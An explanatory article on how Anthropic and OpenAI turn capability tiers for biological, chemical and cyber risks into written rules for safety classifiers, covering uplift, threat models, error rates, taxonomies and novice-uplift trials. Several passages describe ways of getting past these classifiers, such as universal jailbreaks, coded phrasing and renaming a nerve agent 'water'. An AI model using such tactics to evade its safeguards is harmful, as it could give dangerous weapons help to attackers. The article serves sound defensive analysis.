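# How AI developers turn tiered capability threat models into written classifier rules

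## Capability tiers, uplift and safety classifiers

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which define levels of dangerous ability, called capability tiers, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches each one. One of the main safeguards is the classifier, an automated system separate from the model. It checks users' requests and the model's responses against written rules and blocks or reroutes those the rules cover. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such classifiers.

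AI developers have to turn each capability tier into rules about which text may pass, because a classifier works only on text. A tier describes a person and an outcome, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree who obtains a biological weapon because a model helped. The classifier cannot check the person's degree, laboratory or intentions, and it has to decide while the user waits.

### Threat models, uplift and tiers

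A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and where an AI model would help them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company maintains a threat model for each capability area it tracks, and an internal group of leaders reviews and approves each one. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can trace a plausible causal route to severe harm and can measure the capability involved. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost without the newest AI.

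That last condition depends on uplift, which is the help a model gives an actor beyond what other available tools could give. Any claim about uplift needs a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts harm relative to a world where attackers have only the sorts of tools available in 2023. ChatGPT was released between those dates, so help that an early chatbot could already give counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

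A single fact rarely amounts to uplift. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, it wrote that they did not aim to stop users from extracting commonly available information, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they might do so incidentally. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes the method behind those classifiers, gives three conditions for significant uplift. First, a non-expert must reliably get accurate information, because they usually cannot check it. Second, the model must help with the vast majority of the different questions that come up. Third, its answers must be detailed and specific where general knowledge would not be enough.

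Capability tiers combine threat models with uplift. Anthropic's best-known tier concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this tier when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The current version, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the same kind of actor but covers only chemical and biological weapons. The policy also adds a higher tier for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 labels the two tiers CB-1 and CB-2, and places both models in CB-1.

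OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each area. It says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

| Tier | Who gets the help | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential |
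| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or no one | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with the model connected to equipment, completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
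| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Not specified | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention; or planning and carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal |

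The cybersecurity rows don't specify an actor, so someone drafting rules first has to decide which attackers matter. In biology, the drafter can at least ask what a science graduate would be missing.

Deciding whether a model has reached a tier also takes judgment, and both companies have applied safeguards before they were certain that a model had reached one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety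 overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is the company's first model at that level.

### What a classifier is and where it sits

Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained only to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A developer can put a classifier in three places.

An input classifier screens what the user sends. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to catch harmful requests and attempts to set up a code that would make a harmful response look innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the user's message. An output classifier screens what the model produces. Theirs gives a new score at every token (a piece of text about the size of a short word), estimating whether the complete response would be harmful. Once the score passes a set level, the response stops. Text already on the user's screen stays there, so stopping late can let some harmful text through.

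The third place is the store of past conversations, which offline classifiers check after the event. They cannot stop the exchanges they flag, but they can be larger and slower than real-time classifiers, and Anthropic notes that they can perform better for that reason. Under an October 2024 plan recorded in Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), a small, cheap model would scan the traffic first and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Offline checks also help the company find jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past safeguards) and estimate how often the real-time classifiers block legitimate work.

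Developers handle flagged queries differently. OpenAI's biology monitors block the response and start an automated review, followed by human review when necessary, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Anthropic has used a softer option, the fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Under the policy described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5, would answer queries on some topics.

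Because safeguards of this kind are separate from the model, a company can also change them without building another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

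### Trained refusals, usage policies and classifier policies

Three different things can stand between a user and a dangerous answer, and people often run them together.

Trained refusals are behaviors the main model learns during training, so they are present wherever it is deployed. Until May 2025, Anthropic's standard protections against CBRN misuse included trained refusals but not the new classifiers. Refusals can also be partial. Much of biology is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and OpenAI trains its models to answer dual-use biology requests with high-level insight but withhold step-by-step instructions. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to respond more conservatively to users flagged as potentially high risk.

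Clever prompts can often get around a model's trained refusals. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding separate classifiers, using jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14 percent of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused more than 95 percent. These tests were automated and covered only chemical weapons, and persistent human attackers are a harder test.

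A usage policy is a public document that tells customers what they may and may not do with a product. It covers much more than a capability tier does. Anthropic reserves its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and research on social effects. A developer enforces its usage policy against people and accounts. OpenAI, for example, says that misuse can lead to suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to the police.

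A classifier policy is the set of written rules for what a classifier should allow and block. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, but it is separate from and narrower than the company's public Constitution, which shapes how its models behave in general. Anthropic built the classifier constitution by sorting uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but also bear on the threat model. In the chemical-weapons example from Sharma and colleagues, the harmful side includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the harmless side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained without the harmless entries tends to block too much.

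A usage policy, the model's own refusals and a safety classifier can produce different results for the same request. A request for help with a fake invoice breaches any usage policy that bans fraud, and the model may well refuse it, but a classifier for biological weapons should let it through. If a vaccine researcher asks for help with a difficult virology protocol, the usage policy permits the work, but the classifier may still block the request.

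### Counting a classifier's errors

A false positive is a request that the classifier blocks although the rules allow it, such as a pharmacy student's question about how a common painkiller works. A false negative is a prohibited request that the classifier lets through, such as a question about how to purify a restricted chemical.

Recall is the share of requests forbidden by the rules that the classifier blocks. If 50 requests are forbidden and the classifier blocks 45 of them, recall is 90 percent. Precision is the share of blocked requests that the rules forbid. If the classifier blocks 60 requests in all, including those 45, precision is 75 percent.

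A classifier's precision drops sharply when forbidden requests are rare, as attempts to build weapons presumably are. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In an invented case of a million requests, 100 break the rules and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of the others, it stops about 3,800 harmless requests. Its precision is then only about 2.4 percent despite its 95 percent recall, meaning that roughly 39 of every 40 blocked requests are harmless.

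Companies do not always count the same thing when they publish figures about their classifiers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and said separately that it had chosen a wider safety margin. A safety margin consists of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Under that definition, a harmless request inside the margin does not count as a false positive, even though the user is still blocked.

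### The chain from threshold to decision

Between the tier and the blocked request lie several pieces of work, each of which takes the previous one as its input.

1. Threshold. The company names an actor and an outcome, such as a person with basic technical training who obtains a biological weapon.
2. Threat model. Specialists work out the routes by which that actor might succeed and the points at which a model would help. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, among others, and concluded that the routes of highest priority take weeks to months and require dozens of queries.
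3. List of tasks. The company picks out the tasks along those routes where help would matter most.
4. Written rules. The tasks become a classifier policy, with permitted and forbidden categories in ordinary language.
5. Training data or prompt. The company either gives the rules to a general-purpose model as instructions or uses them to generate examples for training a specialized one. Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted classifiers and then moved to trained ones, which let them repair particular weaknesses and can cut computing costs.
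6. Decision. The classifier scores a live request or response, and the system allows, blocks or reroutes it.

Classifier rules leave out much of the original capability threshold. A rule can forbid a task, but it can't distinguish a novice from a professor when both send the same text. Rules also leave out the time scale, since the threat model concerns a project lasting weeks, while a real-time classifier has to act on the current exchange.

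Errors can arise in the rules or in how the classifier applies them, and the two kinds need different fixes. Over-inclusive rules cover requests that do not serve the harm in the threat model, and under-inclusive rules leave out requests that do. In both cases the classifier may be following its rules perfectly, so more training on the same rules will not help. An enforcement error is a decision that departs from the rules, and better training data may fix it. An over-broad rule, an enforcement error and a deliberate safety margin all look the same to a biologist whose question has been blocked. Outsiders have limited means of telling them apart because Anthropic withholds the details of the threat models it has prioritized, for fear of encouraging the misuse they describe.

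## From a capability threshold to the tasks worth blocking

A threshold that mentions a novice and a biological weapon doesn't specify which biology questions a classifier should block. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how they narrowed the choice. They started from similar thresholds, but OpenAI focused on the steps an attacker must complete and Anthropic on how much help the attacker would need.

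### OpenAI's search for critical steps

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It built the threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology.

They began with scenarios that each specified a type of actor (its motives, resources and abilities), a biological agent, a route to a weapon and an estimate of the damage. OpenAI gave priority to scenarios that were plausible given the current state of science and AI, that passed a significant threshold of harm, and in which AI's help was central. It also wanted scenarios whose lessons could apply to other cases.

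The group then mapped what OpenAI calls the weaponization lifecycle, the phases through which an actor might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They linked dozens of tactics and techniques to these phases and noted where an actor would turn to a model, for example to look something up, interpret an image or delegate a computer task. OpenAI also used the lifecycle to estimate that an actor would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months to cause harm with its help.

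To decide which steps mattered most, OpenAI looked for what it calls critical steps. A step had to pass three tests:

1. Weaponization requires it, so an actor who fails at it slows down significantly or gives up.
2. It is common across several types of actor, such as states, terrorist organizations and people acting alone.
3. AI plays a central part in helping the actor complete it, whether through knowledge, automation, analysis, code or the interpretation of images.

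OpenAI also kept a list of semi-critical steps, which are common and which AI makes easier, but which some attackers could do without.

Each test removes tasks from the list. The second removes methods that only one kind of actor would use, even if that actor is unusually capable. The third would probably remove renting laboratory space, which might be necessary for every attacker but is a task where a model has little to add. The third test also needs repeating, because the tasks in which AI can play a central part change as models improve. OpenAI accepts that its analysis depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It says its threat model could change if states become more hostile to each other, if public models prove unexpectedly capable, or if the number or regulation of companies that do contract laboratory work changes.

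OpenAI turned the results into categories of content, which it used to train the model, build its monitors and pick out accounts for human review. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran argues that the estimate of weeks or months shaped the whole system. In Teran's account, OpenAI looked for prolonged misuse and for the steps where help would be most dangerous, rather than trying to block every potentially dangerous question. But OpenAI's monitors also check every turn of every conversation with the agent, so a single question can still trigger them.

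### Why OpenAI added a pathway for experts

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but its threat model has two pathways. In one, the AI model helps novices acquire, or create and deploy, known biological threats. In the other, it helps experts create, modify and deploy them. OpenAI says the specialists it consulted identified the expert pathway during threat modeling, and that it put safeguards against that pathway in place before launch.

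The addition covers a gap between OpenAI's tiers. The High tier concerns novices and known threats, while the expert part of the Critical tier concerns novel threats. An expert who uses a model to speed up work on a known threat fits neither, even though they already have the laboratory skills that a novice lacks.

OpenAI's tests of the product also suggested that trained people would gain a lot from it. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers changing fields, if they had enough experience and judgment to use its answers. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced actor. The experts were most worried about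 a resourceful, persistent novice. However, these were opinions formed after a few hours of use, not measurements of what anyone managed to do.

When the threat model includes experts, the rules have to cover different text. Rules designed only to stop novices can allow an answer that only someone with years of training would understand, but that answer might be among the most useful things a model could give an expert. The expert pathway also includes modifying known threats, which is absent from the novice pathway, and modifying organisms is an ordinary part of biological research. The rules therefore come much closer to legitimate work than the novice threshold alone would require.

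### Anthropic's uplift and attack models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it should find the most salient and likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. It did not promise to block every route. It also set no precise target for robustness, because it lacked solid real-world statistics for estimating the risk.

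In its uplift model, Anthropic estimates that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. According to Anthropic, the experts it consulted said the work depends on knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often has one or more bottlenecks.

Anthropic derived its attack model from that estimate. Someone who needs dozens of good answers needs a jailbreak that works across the whole range of relevant questions. The jailbreak also has to leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, because a novice who gets bad advice at a bottleneck will probably fail there. Anthropic treated both properties as matters of degree and aimed its defenses mainly at jailbreaks that had both, which it called "highly effective universal jailbreaks".

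A lot depends on the uplift model being right. Anthropic expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Such gaps in access would seriously hinder a project that needs steady help for weeks, but would matter far less to someone who could get everything they needed in an afternoon.

Anthropic considered the possibility that a non-expert might use a model briefly to make a much better plan and then spend months carrying it out without AI. The company was not confident how likely this was, but it thought that an attacker with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. It therefore left threats that didn't involve sustained use of a model out of its primary analysis for the time being. Its classifiers were still meant to block such uses, so the exclusion mainly limited how much protection Anthropic claimed. The company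 also claimed less protection against approaches to these weapons that differed from the ones it had studied.

A small trial in Anthropic's own report gives some reason to doubt the exclusion. The company asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that ran a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search.

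Anthropic ran the trial to find out whether that jailbreak damaged the model's answers, and the result suggests that it did. The trial also suggests that an unrestricted model can help novices plan within two days. But it doesn't show whether a better plan would bring anyone closer to a weapon, and groups of eight are too small to establish much.

Anthropic's tier covered all CBRN weapons, but its first classifiers for that tier covered only biological ones, which narrowed the work further. Each of these assumptions removes tasks from the main target of the safeguards, or at least gives them less weight.

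| Assumption | What gets less attention | When the assumption would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is biological (Anthropic's first classifiers) | Chemical, radiological and nuclear tasks | The attacker chooses another kind of weapon |
| The attacker needs help for weeks or months (both companies) | Isolated facts and short exchanges | One short session produces a plan that the attacker can carry out alone |
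| The attacker lacks expertise (Anthropic's threshold) | Help that only a specialist could use | A trained scientist uses the model |
| The attacker follows a route the company has studied (both companies) | Help with other approaches | The attacker knows or finds another approach |
| The most important steps are necessary and common to several kinds of actor (OpenAI) | Optional steps and unusual methods | A capable actor works in an unusual way |

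### What the classifier sees instead of the actor

Because a classifier cannot identify who is asking, its rule writers have to look for features of the text that tend to go with a dangerous person. They can use the type of task, the level of detail, whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether the user claims to be authorized. These features are only proxies, so any of them can appear in a harmless request or be missing from a dangerous one.

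Legitimate and harmful projects can share the same task, so the type of task is an imperfect proxy, though the most obvious one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A rule against growing it would stop the vaccine developers, but anyone could get around an exception for vaccines by claiming to be working on one.

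A task can also sound safer than it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a grant application that a customer of an unauthorized reseller wrote with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The research concerned genes that help certain viruses evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work because the application focused on weakening a virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful for preserving or strengthening a virus's ability to evade immunity. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

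Level of detail is a better basis for deciding what to block when the user is a novice than when the user is an expert. OpenAI withholds step-by-step help on dual-use topics, which makes sense if the user cannot fill in the missing steps. An expert often can, and may gain more from advice about which approach to choose than from instructions for carrying it out. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was more accurate than OpenAI's earlier models at identifying the actions that would cause the most harm for the least effort. Such an answer could be short and contain no instructions.

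A detailed answer can also look more dangerous than it is, because the details may be wrong. A novice who follows them could lose weeks. A classifier that blocks such an answer applies its rules correctly but doesn't prevent any uplift.

Companies try to leave common facts alone because blocking information that is available elsewhere seems to achieve little. But published information can still be very hard to find. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten difficult biology questions that depended mainly on thorough searches of the scientific literature, and some of the answers were in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The experts who tested the agent for OpenAI thought it could do days of research in minutes. Every fact in such an answer might be public even though a novice would never have found them all or known that they belonged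 together.

Availability also depends on who is looking. An experienced virologist may know which paper to read, so a summary of it gives them little uplift, but it gives a novice a great deal. A rule based on whether the information is public treats both requests the same way.

Authorization matters especially in cybersecurity because a tester hired by a company to attack its network may send the same request as an intruder, and only the company's permission separates them. Anyone can claim to have permission, and even a true claim may not rule out an intruder. Anthropic investigated a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies and who claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards from them for reporting security flaws.

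In biology, users may instead mention the institution where they work. Anthropic became more concerned about one application for funding to alter a virus because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had already blocked the requests, and the affiliation helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further. A more careful applicant could have left the affiliation out. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

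A user who openly states a harmful purpose is easier to catch, but Anthropic notes that such openness is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, so rules that depend on stated intent will work best against the people least likely to succeed.

In May 2025, Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to get significant help by asking about seemingly benign topics, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. The company was describing a design goal, and it offered little evidence that the classifiers could meet it. But by September 2026, it had concluded that nobody could reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It now says that safe access in these areas also requires evidence about accounts and institutions.

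### How much help novices get from AI

Researchers can partly test the companies' assumptions about uplift by giving novices a model and seeing what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet.

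The participants worked separately in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the work, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the results. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

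The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the one core task that most participants completed, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling.

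So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models transformed novices' abilities in the laboratory, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

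The study gives mixed support to Anthropic's uplift model. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 for someone who attended 37 sessions. Almost none of them completed the core tasks, which fits the view that a few queries would not be enough for a novice. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video can show physical techniques that are hard to learn from text.

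A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

AI made a much larger difference in work that people could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards.

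The two studies used many of the same models, so the tasks probably explain more of the difference in results than the models do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That would be a reason to rank planning, design and analysis above hands-on technique among the tasks worth blocking, though not a decisive one, since a correct answer on a test is still a long way from a working weapon.

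OpenAI's own test of novices was much shorter. It gave people with technical backgrounds outside biology two 60-minute quizzes about making dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. For one biological agent, scores averaged 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without it. For the other, they averaged 36.9 percent with it and 37.8 percent without. OpenAI concluded that the product had no large effect. It also cited the test as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge piece by piece across several sessions. The test only weakly supports the second claim, because OpenAI's threat model assumes weeks or months of effort and each quiz lasted an hour.

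### Why the trial and the Fable 5 warning can both be right

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it defined as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. This is compatible with a trial in which people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it, because the two findings concern different models and different people.

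The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and a few newer ones were added before it ended in August 2025. Anthropic's warning came a year later and concerned a more capable model. In its September 2026 account of misuse, the company says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the newest models could do.

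Anthropic's August statement discusses sophisticated actors who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it mentions state weapons programs, so it was not mainly about undergraduates either. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards. In assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It was less sure about novices. According to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the launch, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons.

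The evidence also differs in kind. Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic relied on assessments of what its model could do. It is possible that 2025 models gave novices little help in the laboratory and that a 2026 model could greatly help a trained scientist. How much Fable 5 would help a novice remains uncertain.

A change in who uses a model can matter as much for classifier rules as a change in the model itself. Anthropic designed its earlier biology classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. In two of the cases it later investigated, trained researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, in projects that could have led to medicines or to harmful compounds. The classifier let most of that work through, as Anthropic had intended.

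## Writing the rules

After choosing which tasks to block, a company has to describe them in words a classifier can apply. OpenAI published categories for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. In July 2026, Anthropic published categories for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Both companies sort material by risk, but they use different criteria.

### Two published taxonomies

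OpenAI has three main categories of biological content, and Anthropic has four categories of cybersecurity work.

| Category | What belongs in it | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weaponization | Help associated with real bioweapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse everyone |
| OpenAI, high-risk dual use | Any "meaningfully uplifting" help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Withhold detailed, actionable help, with a planned exception for vetted customers |
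| OpenAI, low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory or computational research or to acquire materials for high-risk work | Answer |
| Anthropic, prohibited | Activities that offer far more to attackers than to defenders, such as developing malware or ransomware | Block all requests |
| Anthropic, high-risk dual use | Activities with high potential for harm that security professionals also do every day, such as breaking into a network to test it | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
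| Anthropic, low-risk dual use | Activities that tend to help defense more than attack, such as scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Anthropic, benign | Routine defensive and IT work with little or no chance of abuse, such as installing patches or analyzing logs | Allow, though the safety margin may catch some requests |

OpenAI and Anthropic use different criteria to decide what to ban outright. OpenAI reserves its top category for help that hardly anyone could need for a good reason, so its ban should deny legitimate biologists very little, provided the company has judged legitimate use correctly. Anthropic weighs an activity's value to attackers against its value to defenders. Its ban will deny some legitimate users help they need, because it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques,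 such as evading antivirus software.

In the middle categories, OpenAI draws the line by how much an answer would help, so a user can still get a general explanation of a sensitive topic. Anthropic mostly sorts by activity, although it counts high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign.

OpenAI's three categories leave gaps. Instructions for a routine experiment on a purified protein go beyond the general explanations that count as low-risk, but they don't involve a self-replicating agent, as the high-risk category requires. Toxins don't replicate, so they also fall outside the high-risk definition. OpenAI calls these three categories the most important parts of its taxonomy, so unpublished parts may cover such cases. Anthropic instead lists what its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover, including fraud, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers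 block some of these.

Small differences in wording can determine whether an activity is prohibited in Anthropic's lists. The company prohibits debugging malware but treats reverse-engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) as benign, though an attacker and an analyst might both ask why a piece of hostile code crashes. It also prohibits phishing that delivers malware, while a scam without malware is out of scope.

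### What a classifier needs to know

Much of the text in these policies lists activities. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published, for example, covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 contains the substances that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A classifier has to recognize these chemicals, including under other names, and each stage of the work, even when a user describes it indirectly. In a public demonstration of the method, one successful tactic was to replace the name of a nerve agent with "water".

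The drafters borrowed a treaty's list of chemicals, so they did not have to decide for themselves which were dangerous enough to include. But the treaty's schedule was meant to control chemicals rather than conversations about them, and most of the constitution does not apply to a harmful chemical that the schedule omits.

Other rules depend on a judgment of degree, such as OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully uplifting" and an entry in the chemical-weapons constitution that permits "very basic or vague information" about such weapons. To apply these rules, a classifier needs enough expertise in the subject to judge whether an answer is correct, how specific it is and what the user could have done without it. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger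 classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that a lack of knowledge caused some of them.

OpenAI tested its monitor on conversations that biology experts had labeled by hand. Many were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, and others were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor caught 84 percent of the material it should have, and 65 percent of what it flagged belonged in a restricted category. Because the cases were deliberately hard, these figures show how difficult it is to tell high risk from low risk near the border, not how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic. OpenAI says even the experts lack full consensus on some dual-use technologies. It accepts that some high-risk content may get through as a result, but expects its cautious policy to err more often by refusing too much.

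A context test, such as the authorization test in Anthropic's high-risk category, depends on facts outside the conversation. Some entries that seem to describe only an activity also contain a context test. For example, Anthropic prohibits moving stolen data from its owner's devices to a device outside the owner's control, but people also copy files to a cloud provider to make backups, so the classifier would need information about who owns the files.

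In effect, both companies have the people who approve accounts decide who is authorized, rather than relying on their classifiers to establish such facts. Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk category for now, and OpenAI planned to vet customers and then give the approved ones detailed answers.

Anthropic also rates vulnerability finding by comparison with other tools. Its high-risk list includes "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find is in the low-risk category. Applying this test requires current information about what every other widely available model can do.

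The advantage a jailbreak gives an attacker can change while the model's behavior stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when nothing else could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a real advantage. Finding it today would give no advantage, because every scanner already detects it. A classifier has the same problem if its training data reflects what other models could do several months ago.

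### Why constitutions include harmless categories

The harmless side of the chemical-weapons constitution has three parts. One covers ordinary chemistry, such as fermentation, batteries and soap, and another covers harmless subjects outside chemistry. The third covers subjects that are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and counterfeiting, because other safeguards should deal with those.

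Some of the harmless entries share vocabulary with the harmful ones. The harmful list includes scaling up production, purification and systems for releasing a weapon, while the harmless list includes scaling up agricultural production, purifying natural gas and developing "release systems for a computer program". Training on such overlapping entries presumably discourages a classifier from reacting to single words.

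The harmless categories also help a classifier catch more attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from the harmless list, keeping a separate pool of innocent text in both versions. Including the examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40 percent, likely because it let the classifiers block text at a lower score. If a classifier gives ordinary chemistry high scores, its developers have to raise that cutoff to avoid blocking students, and more of the dangerous requests then fall below it. Leaving out any one of the three parts made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that checks responses.

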